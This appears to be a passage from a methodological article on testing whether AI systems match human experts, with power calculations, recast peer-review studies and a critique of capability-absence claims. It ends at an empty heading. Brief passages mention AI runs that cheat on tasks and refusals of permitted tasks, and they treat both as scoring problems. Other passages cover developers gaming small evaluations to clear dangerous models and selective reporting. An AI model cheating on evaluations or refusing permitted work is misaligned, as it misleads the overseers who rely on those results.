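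For the claim that the model needs no more than twice the experts' computing, the margin is a ratio of 0.5, or ln 2 = 0.693 on the logarithmic scale. If the model and the experts are truly equal, a study needs 7.85 × 0.99²/0.693², or about 16 tasks. Excluding a ratio below 0.8 takes about 155 tasks, because the margin shrinks to 0.223. The eight tasks in the study give about 50% power for the 0.5 margin.

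These figures are slightly optimistic. Using the t distribution adds about two tasks to each requirement and lowers the power with eight tasks from 50% to about 40%. The published interval also comes from a bootstrap, and the two bootstrap biases described earlier work in opposite directions.

The assumption of exact parity matters far more. This table gives the number of tasks needed for 80% power, using the normal approximation, if the AI is truly a little better or worse:

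| True ratio, AI to experts | Non-inferiority, margin 0.5 | Equivalence, margins 0.5 and 2 | Non-inferiority, margin 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 24 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 18 | 155 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 19 | 557 |
| 0.84 | 29 | 23 | About 3,200 |
| 0.7 | 68 | 54 | Outside the margin |
| 0.6 | 232 | 183 | Outside the margin |

Equivalence needs fewer tasks than non-inferiority in the lower rows only because it is tested at the 5% level instead of 2.5%. A non-inferiority test needs 4 times as many tasks if the true shortfall is half the margin as it does if there is no shortfall, and 100 times as many if the shortfall is 90% of the margin. If Opus 4.8's true ratio is the estimated 0.84, a study with 16 tasks has 55% power instead of 80%.

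*Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, notes that investigators usually assume the two treatments are equally effective, and that assuming the new one is slightly better considerably reduces the sample needed. A developer could justify a small study by assuming that its system is slightly better than the experts. Planning for a system that is slightly worse but still acceptable is safer, because the test matters most for such a system.

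### What another task, run or expert buys

The σ in these formulas combines three sources of variation. If each of n tasks has m AI runs and k expert attempts, and the comparator is the average expert, then

SE² = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m + σ_h²/k) / n

where σ_b and σ_w are the spreads between tasks and between AI runs, as before, and σ_h is the spread between expert attempts on one task. More experts reduce only the third term, but more tasks reduce all three.

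Suppose the expert average is 1, σ_b is 0.40, σ_w is 0.30 and σ_h is 0.25.

| Tasks | AI runs per task | Expert attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.198 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.161 |
| 8 | Unlimited | 2 | 0.155 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.141 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 0.122 |

Sixteen tasks with one attempt on each side give a slightly smaller standard error than eight tasks with unlimited attempts. Spreading a fixed number of expert attempts over more tasks also reduces the standard error. With six AI runs per task, sixteen expert attempts give a standard error of 0.161 when divided among eight tasks and 0.122 when divided among sixteen.

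With only one expert per task, researchers can't measure how much experts vary or use the best of several as the comparator. Extra attempts also reduce the variance of the best score more slowly than that of the average. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two attempts has 68% of the variance of a single attempt, while their average has 50%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same split for an agent's success rate. To illustrate it, they simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error for the wider population of tasks was 0.073, and variation between runs contributed very little to it. Their variance components imply a standard error of about 0.11 with one run per task, 0.081 with five and 0.071 with an unlimited number.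 Increasing the number of tasks to 40, with 20 runs on each, would reduce it to 0.052.

AI runs are cheap enough that a few per task are still worthwhile. If C is the cost of a task including its expert attempts, and c is the cost of one AI run, the most efficient number of runs is

m = √[(C/c) × σ_w² / (σ_b² + σ_h²/k)]

The spreads in the example give about four runs per task, using Jaffe and Sherburn's costs of $9,123 per expert attempt and $282 per run of their best model, and pricing the about 30 hours of work on each task at the experts' $119 an hour. The six runs they used were reasonable, but sixty would have wasted money for a claim about research tasks in general.

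### When the tasks are fixed

If the claim covers only the tasks in the study, σ_b drops out and more runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, from three models in two software frameworks. A model's overall score from one pass through the problems had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. Showing non-inferiority between two equal systems on those problems with a margin of 2 points would require at least nine passes by each system, but many papers report only one.

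Knopov and Shvai work out the design for a similar situation, comparing two methods of training a model, where the unit is a complete training run. In their two-level model, a run's score is the method's true average, plus a deviation from the random seed (the arbitrary starting point of training), plus an error from the choice of test items. The deviation has variance σ² and the error has variance v. With n runs per method, each scored on its own sample of test items, the difference between the methods' average scores has variance 2(σ² + v)/n. A larger test set reduces only v, so beyond some point only more training runs help.

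In practice all runs usually share one test set. The observed variance between runs, s², then already contains everything that matters for a claim about that test set, and adding v would overstate the requirement. For one sentiment-classification task, that mistake would raise the number of runs per method from 5 to 20. The formula for equivalence at true parity and 80% power is

n = 2 × 8.56 s² / δ²

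The comparison of two methods described earlier used two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, which gave it only a 3% chance of passing. Based on its standard deviation between runs of 0.0080, it needed 11 runs per method, or 12 after a correction for small samples. A margin of 0.02 would require about five runs per method, and a margin of 0.005 would require 45. If the true difference equals the observed 0.0056, 12 runs per method give only 36% power, and about 42 would be needed.

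Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on a grid of 270 simulated designs, varying the spread between seeds, the number of runs from 2 to 20, the methods' accuracy and the true difference. They repeated each design 2,000 times. With at least five runs per method and a predicted power of at least 20%, the prediction was never off by more than 2.5 percentage points. The prediction was unreliable with two or three runs, so they advise using at least five even if the formula gives fewer. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5%, including when they replaced the normal seed effects with skewed or heavy-tailed ones.

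They also tried it on real models, using 25 versions of the language model BERT trained from different seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.002 on one language task and 0.061 on another. Showing equivalence within one percentage point would take five runs per method, the minimum, on the first task and 636 on the second. The number of runs or tasks that is enough on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the number needed on another. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how much of a benchmark researchers must run to reach the same verdicts as the full benchmark. They would need 15% of the tasks for one benchmark, 25% for another and 90% for SWE-bench Verified.

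### Sizing a study from a pilot

Researchers rarely know σ beforehand, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate of it. Knopov and Shvai calculated a requirement of 12 runs from two runs per method, but the same data were compatible with a requirement anywhere from 4 runs to thousands. They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by a main study with fresh runs.

A test of this procedure used the 1,000 real training runs mentioned earlier, which differed only in their random seed, so the true difference between methods was zero. Each of 5,000 repetitions drew a pilot of five runs per method, used the formula to set the size of the main study, and drew that study from the remaining runs. The formula was set for an 80% pass rate, but the main studies passed 66% of the time with one margin and 60% with a tighter one. Two-thirds of the pilots led to a main study that was too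 small. An estimated variance is more often too low than too high, and the ten pilot runs had a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

Their remedy is to replace the pilot's variance with its upper 80% confidence bound, which is 1.74 times as large for a pilot of this size. The pass rates rose to 80% and 78%. The average number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 and from 77 to 121. This evidence comes from one collection of models and two margins, but the first cause of undersized studies applies to any pilot.

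This also applies to the calculation for Opus 4.8, which uses a standard deviation estimated from eight tasks. If the log ratios are normally distributed, the upper 80% confidence bound on the variance is 1.83 times the estimate. Using that bound raises the required number of tasks from 16 to 29, and from 155 to 284.

### What expert time costs

With two experts per task, 16 tasks require 32 expert attempts. These would cost about $292,000 at Jaffe and Sherburn's average cost and take about 2,100 hours at their median of 67 hours per attempt. The 155 tasks would require 310 attempts, which would cost $2.8 million and occupy about ten people full time for a year. Six runs per task of Jaffe and Sherburn's best model would add only $27,000 for the 16 tasks or $262,000 for the 155. The experts also need experience in each task's field, so a laboratory with enough money may still be unable to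 recruit them.

### When the budget is too small

Where possible, pairing results by task is the easiest way to improve precision. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 4.8 in two configurations on the same tasks and estimated the ratio between them at 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. With independent results, the interval would have run from about 0.37 to 3.0, and matching the paired precision would have taken more than five times as many tasks. The requirements of 16 and 155 tasks already include this gain, because each AI run is compared with the experts' result on the same task.

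Pairing can also increase the number of runs needed. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons of training methods, runs that shared a seed had negatively correlated scores. A paired study would have needed 36 runs in total for the first comparison and 28 for the second, while an unpaired study would have needed 28 and 20. Two training methods can respond differently to the same seed, so researchers should check the correlation in a pilot.

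Using a finer score can reduce the number of attempts needed by more than pairing does. Splitting normally distributed scores into passes and failures at the median discards about 36% of the information about a small difference, so the study needs about 57% more attempts. Pass-or-fail scoring requires many tasks even when the comparison is paired. If the two sides perform equally well, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is 7.85 times the share on which they disagree, divided by the square of the margin, δ². In Patodiya's comparison of two coding models, that share was 17% and the margin was 3 percentage points, so the study needed about 1,500 tasks but had only 542.

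Some continuous outcomes also vary much less than others, so they need fewer tasks. On final score, Opus 4.8 achieved 1.01 times the experts' improvement over a weak solution, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.37. The standard deviation between tasks is about 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, so excluding a ratio below 0.8 takes about 24 tasks, compared with 155 for computing time. But a test on final score supports a different claim. A laboratory short of computing will care how long the model takes to reach a result, and a 20% smaller improvement may matter more or less to it than 25% more computing.

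Several groups can pool their tasks if they agree on the margin, the budgets, the scoring and the rules for experts. Twenty groups with eight tasks each would have 160 tasks, just over the 155 needed. But the groups will differ in their tasks and experts, which adds variance that only more groups can reduce. If the groups' true average log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, twenty groups with eight tasks each would give about 70% power at the 0.8 margin, and five groups with 32 tasks each would give about 47%.

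Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar benefit from variety when ranking AI models. They used nearly 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how reliable a ranking would be under different designs. On their scale, 1 means that measured differences between models reflect only lasting differences. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Within a single benchmark, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10, because the models had run in too few software frameworks. These projections are about ranking models, not comparing them with human experts, but they are a reason not to fill a quota with near-copies of the same task.

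If none of this is enough, researchers can state in advance that the study can test only a wide margin. With eight tasks and Opus 4.8's spread, a study has 80% power, after allowing for the t distribution, to show that a model at true parity needs no more than about 3.2 times the experts' computing. The claim should then say "needs no more than 3.2 times the computing", because few readers would take "matches experts" to allow so large a shortfall.

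## Recasting claims based on expert review of ideas and papers

Judging a research idea or a finished paper usually takes experts, whereas a script can score a trained model. Experts are slow and expensive, so the samples are small. Most of these studies tested for differences rather than against a margin. Any margin applied now is chosen after the data were collected, so it helps to know the smallest margin each result would have passed.

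The main margin here is one point on a ten-point review scale. On the form used by one machine-learning workshop, one point separates a 6, "marginally above acceptance threshold", from a 7, "good paper, accept", so this margin is generous for a claim that AI matches experts.

### Ideas rated before anyone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing with ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that is now long out of date. For each of seven topics, the agent wrote 4,000 candidate ideas, only about 200 of them distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts rated the proposals without knowing their source.

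The table treats each idea's average rating as one observation, with 49 ideas in each group. The p-values are the published ones, corrected for multiple tests. The intervals are uncorrected, which is why the interval for excitement excludes zero.

| Criterion | Human mean (SD) | AI mean (SD) | p | 95% interval, AI minus human | Smallest margin passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 (1.26) | 5.62 (1.39) | 0.03 | +0.23 to +1.29 | Any |
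| Excitement | 4.56 (1.16) | 5.18 (1.33) | 0.08 | +0.12 to +1.12 | Any |
| Feasibility | 6.53 (1.50) | 6.30 (1.27) | 1.00 | −0.79 to +0.33 | 0.79 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 (1.14) | 5.48 (1.23) | 0.58 | −0.10 to +0.86 | 0.10 |
| Overall | 4.69 (1.16) | 4.83 (1.34) | 1.00 | −0.36 to +0.64 | 0.36 |

Si and colleagues concluded that the AI ideas were more novel and "comparable on all other metrics". The intervals justify the claim of comparability, although the large p-values do not. At a margin of one point, the AI ideas pass the non-inferiority test on all five criteria, and at half a point they pass on all but feasibility.

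However, the human ideas were not especially strong. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared experts' middling ideas with the best an agent could find among thousands. When the first author picked the AI ideas by hand, their average overall score rose from 4.83 to 5.32.

### The same kind of ideas after 100 hours of work

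Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work. A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested the methods by randomly assigning 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five reviews per project.

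The standard deviations can be calculated from the published p-values. For novelty, the p-value of 0.586 corresponds to a t statistic of 0.55. Dividing the difference of 0.17 by 0.55 gives a standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of 1.03 between projects. For the other criteria, the correction for multiple tests has to be undone first. For excitement and overall score, this leaves a range of possible values. The table uses the largest, but the smallest gives the same verdicts.

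| Criterion | Human mean | AI mean | SD | p | 95% interval | Non-inferiority, 1 point | Equivalence, 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.90 | 4.73 | 1.03 | 0.59 | −0.81 to +0.47 | Passed | Passed |
| Excitement | 4.48 | 3.90 | 1.09 | 0.18 | −1.26 to +0.09 | Undecided | Not shown |
| Effectiveness | 4.78 | 4.13 | 1.64 | 0.27 | −1.67 to +0.36 | Undecided | Not shown |
| Overall | 3.97 | 3.41 | 1.05 | 0.18 | −1.21 to +0.09 | Undecided | Not shown |

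The data support the claim that executed AI ideas match executed human ideas on only one criterion, novelty, and correcting for testing four criteria would make even that result borderline. None of the differences is significant, but that alone does not establish a match. At a margin of half a point, the results for all four criteria are inconclusive.

A study of this size could not have shown equivalence within any margin below 0.52 standard deviations, even if the two groups had scored exactly the same. With 24 and 19 projects, the 90% confidence interval extends 1.683 × √(1/24 + 1/19), or 0.52, standard deviations each way. That is between 0.53 and 0.85 points, depending on the criterion. If the groups were truly equal, an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within half a point on the overall score would require about 69 projects per group. At 103 hours per project, that is more than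 14,000 hours of researchers' time.

The study would, though, have had about an 86% chance of passing if the AI and human ideas had truly been equal overall. Its failure is therefore mild evidence that they were not equal.

If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the overall difference becomes −0.59, with an interval from −1.04 to −0.14, which excludes zero. Using this method, Si and colleagues found human ideas significantly better on every main criterion except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, just as runs on the same task are not, so the interval is too narrow. Si and colleagues reported both analyses and concluded that they lacked the power to confirm that the two groups differed.

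Attrition adds some uncertainty. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One project ended because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method, and the study excluded it. An intention-to-treat analysis would have counted that project as a failure for whichever side wrote the idea.

### The fall in scores and the final gap

The study's significant finding is that scores fell further for AI ideas than for human ideas between the proposal and the finished project. AI ideas lost 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement, 1.88 on effectiveness and 1.98 overall. Human ideas lost 0.63 points overall and almost nothing on the other three. The difference was significant on all four measures, with corrected p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. Because the study compared each idea's final score with its own proposal score, 43 projects were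 enough to detect the difference.

The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores does not establish that the two groups finished level. On the overall score, the AI ideas began 0.79 points ahead and ended 0.56 behind, a swing of 1.35 points. The same swing would have left the groups level if the AI ideas had started 1.35 points ahead. The table above leaves the final difference between the groups mostly undecided.

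The final scores do rule out a large AI advantage. The upper limit for the overall score is +0.09, so these AI ideas lost the lead they had as proposals. Once the ideas had been executed, reviewers also began to criticise problems that were not apparent in the proposals, including missing baselines, weak experiments and high computing requirements, and some were disappointed by the results. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human study with an automatic evaluation, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

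Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so even a precise finding that reviewers rate AI proposals as highly as experts' proposals provides little evidence of how good the resulting research would be. This weakens the 2024 parity result more than any small sample could. Both studies also covered only new ways of prompting language models, because researchers could test those with few resources.

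### Two rejections by the original authors

More recent work has tested agents on whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors to answer each question and write a conference paper. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

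In a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the grader has spent months on the same problem. The agents handled all the engineering, but both graders rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two rejections give very little evidence about the agent's acceptance rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of two rejections is (1 − p)². Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − √0.05, or 0.78, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the acceptance rate is 78%. Before the runs, twelve of the paper's coauthors had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better. If that estimate was right, both papers would still fail 49% of the time.

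Kirgis and colleagues base their conclusion on how thorough the grading was and how low the scores were. The graders could identify exactly what was wrong. In one case, the grader called it a "huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying six statistics without success. The logs showed the same faults in both runs, including rejecting promising ideas hastily and leaving more than half the budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software, produced similar failures.

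How low the scores are carries information that a count of low scores leaves out. Suppose the agent's papers were of middling quality and received each score from 1 to 6 equally often. Two scores in the bottom half would occur 25% of the time, but two scores adding up to 3 or less would occur only 8% of the time. If scores instead varied around 3.5 with a standard deviation of one point, an average as low as 1.5 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The strength of the conclusion depends on how much such scores vary. Two papers are not enough to determine that variation or how the agent would do on other research questions.

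The main objection is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Bias of this kind shifts every score in the same direction, so grading more papers would not remove it. But the bias would have to be large to change the verdict, because raising the average from 1.5 to 3.5 takes two points per paper on a six-point scale. Some faults also don't depend on the grader's attitude. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which was enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

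However, nobody measured the size of the bias, because the graders did not score a human attempt made under the same limits. A new team could make one, and graders could read both papers without knowing which was which. Disguising the source may be feasible, at least for short texts. In the 2024 idea study, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right only 50% of the time.

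### One acceptance out of three

Acceptance by blind reviewers avoids that bias, and developers often present it as evidence of parity. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers written entirely by their system to a workshop at the ICLR conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. They described the outcome as encouraging evidence of research "on par with top-tier Machine Learning workshop papers".

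A parity claim would compare the system's acceptance rate with the human rate, which Yamada and colleagues put at 60% to 80% for workshops. With one of three submissions accepted, the exact 95% confidence interval for the system's rate is 1% to 91%. At the lower end, three submissions would yield at least one acceptance only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end they would yield at most one only 2.5% of the time.

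Three papers were too few to show non-inferiority, whatever the reviewers decided. If the human acceptance rate is 70% and the margin is 20 percentage points, the lower confidence limit for the AI's rate has to exceed 50%. Even if all three papers had been accepted, that limit would have been 29%. The AI would need at least six papers, all accepted, to pass.

The three papers were also not a random sample of the system's work. The team chose three of about forty ideas the system had generated, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They disclosed this and said they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it would. One acceptance shows that it can, but does not support a claim about the typical paper.

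Unreported submissions would make such evidence even weaker. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many cheaply generated papers and disclose only the acceptances. A system with a 10% acceptance rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten submissions and an 88% chance in twenty. The interval for the acceptance rate would run from 0.3% to 45% with one acceptance in ten submissions, and from 0.1% to 25% with one in twenty. The number of papers submitted is therefore as important as the number accepted, and developers also have to report how they chose among drafts before submission.

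Blind review can also miss serious errors. Yamada and colleagues inspected the code behind their successful paper and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. They judged the paper to be a borderline workshop paper and thought none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference.

### How random acceptance is

NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in 2014, each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions would have produced an overlap of about a quarter. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers.

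The 2021 experiment gave similar results. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers at an acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of papers. Many disagreements concerned borderline papers, so the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a marginal accept counts as consistent with a reject, and a marginal reject as consistent with an ordinary accept.

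These numbers can be used to estimate how often a weak paper is accepted. Out of 1,000 submissions, each committee would accept 227. They would disagree on 230, about 115 in each direction, so both would accept 112. A paper accepted by one committee has about a 49% chance with the other, and a paper rejected by one still has about a 15% chance. A developer who submitted three papers like those one committee rejected would have a 38% chance of getting at least one accepted by another committee. With ten papers, the chance would be 80%.

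The same randomness limits what a rejection can show. A system that wrote papers exactly as good as the average NeurIPS submission would have both papers rejected 60% of the time if it submitted two. It would take twelve rejections in a row to bring the upper limit on its acceptance rate below the 22.7% for all submissions.

Reviewers agree even less about ideas than about papers. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and checked whether both halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for papers in the NeurIPS experiment and 50% by chance. Such disagreement makes parity harder to show. Accept-or-reject decisions also discard information, so studies should report the ratings as well.

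### Newer systems and AI reviewers

The largest recent comparison, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), uses AI reviewers. It tests a system that runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The system starts from the problem in an accepted conference paper, tries to beat the published method and writes a new paper. *ScientistTwo* reports that the system's papers surpass the average scores of accepted papers at two conferences. The table recasts the scores from Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that was not used to develop the system.

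The margin is half a point. Papers from an earlier system, ScientistOne, average 4.1 with this reviewer and can serve as the floor. Accepted NeurIPS papers average 5.5, so the margin is about a third of their 1.4-point advantage over the floor.

| Source of the problems | Human papers: n, mean (SD) | AI papers: n, mean (SD) | 95% interval | Non-inferiority, 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5, 5.2 (0.7) | 4, 5.4 (0.2) | −0.66 to +1.06 | Undecided |
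| NeurIPS 2025 | 38, 5.5 (0.7) | 33, 5.6 (0.7) | −0.23 to +0.43 | Passed |
| ICML 2026, spotlight papers | 64, 6.1 (0.5) | 49, 5.7 (0.6) | −0.61 to −0.19 | Undecided, significantly worse |

The NeurIPS result, which looks like a proper pass, excludes problems for which the system produced no paper. The system produced papers for 33 of the 38 NeurIPS problems and for 86 of all 107. If the five missing NeurIPS papers received the lowest possible score of 1, the difference would become −0.51, with an interval from −1.11 to +0.10, and the verdict would be undecided. The published comparison therefore supports a claim about the papers the system finishes, not about what a laboratory would get by giving it a problem.

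The result also depends on the AI reviewer treating human and AI papers alike. A 0.3-point preference for AI-written papers would be enough to undo the NeurIPS pass. In the shadow evaluations, the same reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of work whose final versions the experts scored 2 and 1 out of 6. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, reports that the reviewer gave that system's papers an average of 5.00, while a panel of experts gave them 3.23. Leniency would not matter if it applied equally to human papers, but the panel read only papers from FARS, so the comparison cannot show whether it does.

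*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its AI reviewer agrees with human decisions about as often as human reviewers agree with one another, at 66% for papers published after the model's training data ended. A reviewer could reach that figure on human-written papers and still overrate papers written by an AI.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that nine human reviewers scored 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and judged them on a par with accepted human papers. They contrast this with the two rejections in the shadow evaluations, which used the same Opus 4.8 model, and suggest that a better system around a model can overcome its limits. They also caution that ScientistTwo's developers ran the evaluation and that the tasks differ. ScientistTwo's problems came with datasets and automatic measures of success, while the shadow evaluations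 posed open questions. The claim of parity also needs a confidence interval. With 33 papers in each group, a 90% interval for the difference in mean scores would extend 0.41 standard deviations each way, and more if individual reviewers were consistently harsh or lenient.

Smaller studies can support only very wide margins. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-generated papers and 15 human-written papers on detecting eye disease, without knowing which were which. The design is careful, but a 90% interval for the difference in mean ratings would extend 0.90 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

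The wording of the outcome can also make a result look closer to parity than it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to compare peer reviews written by GPT-5.2 with those written by people. GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded that of the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, based on 109 judgments. That figure counts ties in the AI's favour, and the human's review was better on the other 51.4%. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, GPT-5.2 would have been better on only 28.6%. A non-inferiority test needs wins, ties and losses reported separately, with a margin on the difference between wins and losses.

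## Declaring that AI has, or has not, reached expert level

The same study may be used to support opposite claims about an AI system. A laboratory that wants to replace researchers with the system needs evidence that it is good enough, while a developer that wants to release it without extra safeguards needs evidence that it can't yet do dangerous research.

A failed non-inferiority test doesn't prove a developer's claim that its AI has not reached expert level, because even an AI that equals the experts will usually fail the test in a small study (84% of the time in the earlier example with eight tasks and a margin of 0.20). If developers could treat a failure as proof that a capability is absent, the easiest way to clear a dangerous model would be to test it on very few tasks.

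To show that an AI falls short of experts, researchers have to reject the null hypothesis that it is within the margin or better (Δ ≥ −δ). They reject it if the upper limit of the confidence interval for Δ lies below −δ.

### Three verdicts

A 95% interval then leads to one of three verdicts:

- The AI matches the experts if the whole interval lies above the margin. This includes an AI that is better than the experts.
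- The AI falls short if the whole interval lies below the margin.
- The result is undecided if the interval includes the margin.

"Matches" and "falls short" each carry at most a 2.5% risk of error and, as with TOST, testing both needs no correction.

The table applies the rule to three of Jaffe and Sherburn's compute-efficiency ratios, with a margin of 0.5 (up to twice the expert's computing).

| Model | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Verdict at 0.5 | Margins that give the same verdict |
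|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | Falls short | Above 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | Undecided | 0.45 and above |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | Matches | Any |

Eight tasks were enough for a firm conclusion on o1 and Opus 5.5 because both are far from the margin. Opus 5.5 attempted only seven tasks, and using the t distribution to correct for the small sample would reduce its lower limit from 1.15 to about 1.0. The result would still support the claim that it matches the experts at the 0.5 margin, but the claim that it beats them would be in doubt.

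### Caution works in the opposite direction

The earlier advice on refusals, cheating and budgets was for people who want to show parity, so it guards against overstating the AI's performance. When someone wants to show that a capability is absent, anything that lowers the AI's score makes the claim easier to support.

| Choice | Cautious for "matches" | Cautious for "falls short" |
|---|---|---|
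| Refused tasks | Score them as zero | Test a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
| Runs that cheated | Score them as zero | Close the loophole and rerun the task |
| Several AI runs | Use the average | Use the best, if a user could pick it out |
| Human comparator | Best of several experts | Average expert |
| AI's budget | No more than the experts had | The most that a likely user would spend |

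Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to improve each model's performance, so their evidence is stronger for claims that a model matches experts than for claims that it falls short. When they made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18) and cost 53% more. An improvement of this size probably wouldn't change the verdict on o1, because its upper limit would have to rise 3.6-fold to reach the margin.

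### What each error costs

A developer can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless model as dangerous, or miss a dangerous model by treating it as harmless. The error level should depend on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $2 million, and leaving them off a model that needs them would cost $38 million more than installing them. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected cost of declaring it absent is $38p million, and the expected cost of declaring it present is $2(1 − p) million. These are equal when p = 2/(2 + 38), or 5%, so the developer should declare the capability absent only if p is below 5%. With a flat prior, p equals the p-value of the test for "falls short", so 5% is the right level for that test.

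If a miss would cost $198 million, the level drops to 1%. The table shows the consequences for a study with eight tasks, a margin of 0.5 and the spread of Opus 4.8's results.

| Cost of a miss | Test level | Estimated ratio must be below | Chance of clearing a model with a true ratio of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 million | 5% | 0.26 | 55% |
| $198 million | 1% | 0.17 | 24% |

The stricter level makes a miss less likely, but it raises the false alarm rate for this harmless model from 45% to 76%. Doubling the number of tasks to 16 would lower the rate to about 41%.

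The margin should also depend on the stakes. For a parity claim, the margin should be narrower when a shortfall would be more serious, such as 0.8 instead of 0.5. For an absence claim, the margin is set at the weakest model that could still do the harm, so it should be wider when the potential harm is greater. If a model with a ratio of 0.25 could be dangerous, the estimate would have to be below 0.09 to support an absence claim at the 1% level. o1 would still fall short of expert level at that margin, but the result would be undecided at a margin of 0.1.

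### Anthropic's declaration about Claude Opus 5.5

Developers already claim that their AI has not reached expert level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development.

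The claim about substitution compares the model with Anthropic's own staff. The main figure on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) is Opus 5.5's score of 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. If staff solved every problem in the test, they score 100% by construction, and the 85% threshold amounts to a margin of 15 percentage points.

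The summary gives no confidence interval for the 55.8%, but this matters little. If the problems are independent and scored as solved or not, about a dozen would be enough to put the upper limit below 85%. The 85% itself is harder to accept, because it is the company's own judgment and the summary doesn't explain it. A model that solves just over half of such problems could still speed up research considerably.

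The claim about acceleration compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. "Do not show" is weaker than "show that a doubling is absent", which would require an upper limit on the speedup below 2-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card estimated the speedup as at least 1.5-fold, which can't rule out a doubling because it is only a lower limit.

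Anthropic also described external testing as consistent with its conclusion. The tester, METR (2026), had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An undecided result is equally consistent with the capability being absent or present.

### METR's later estimate

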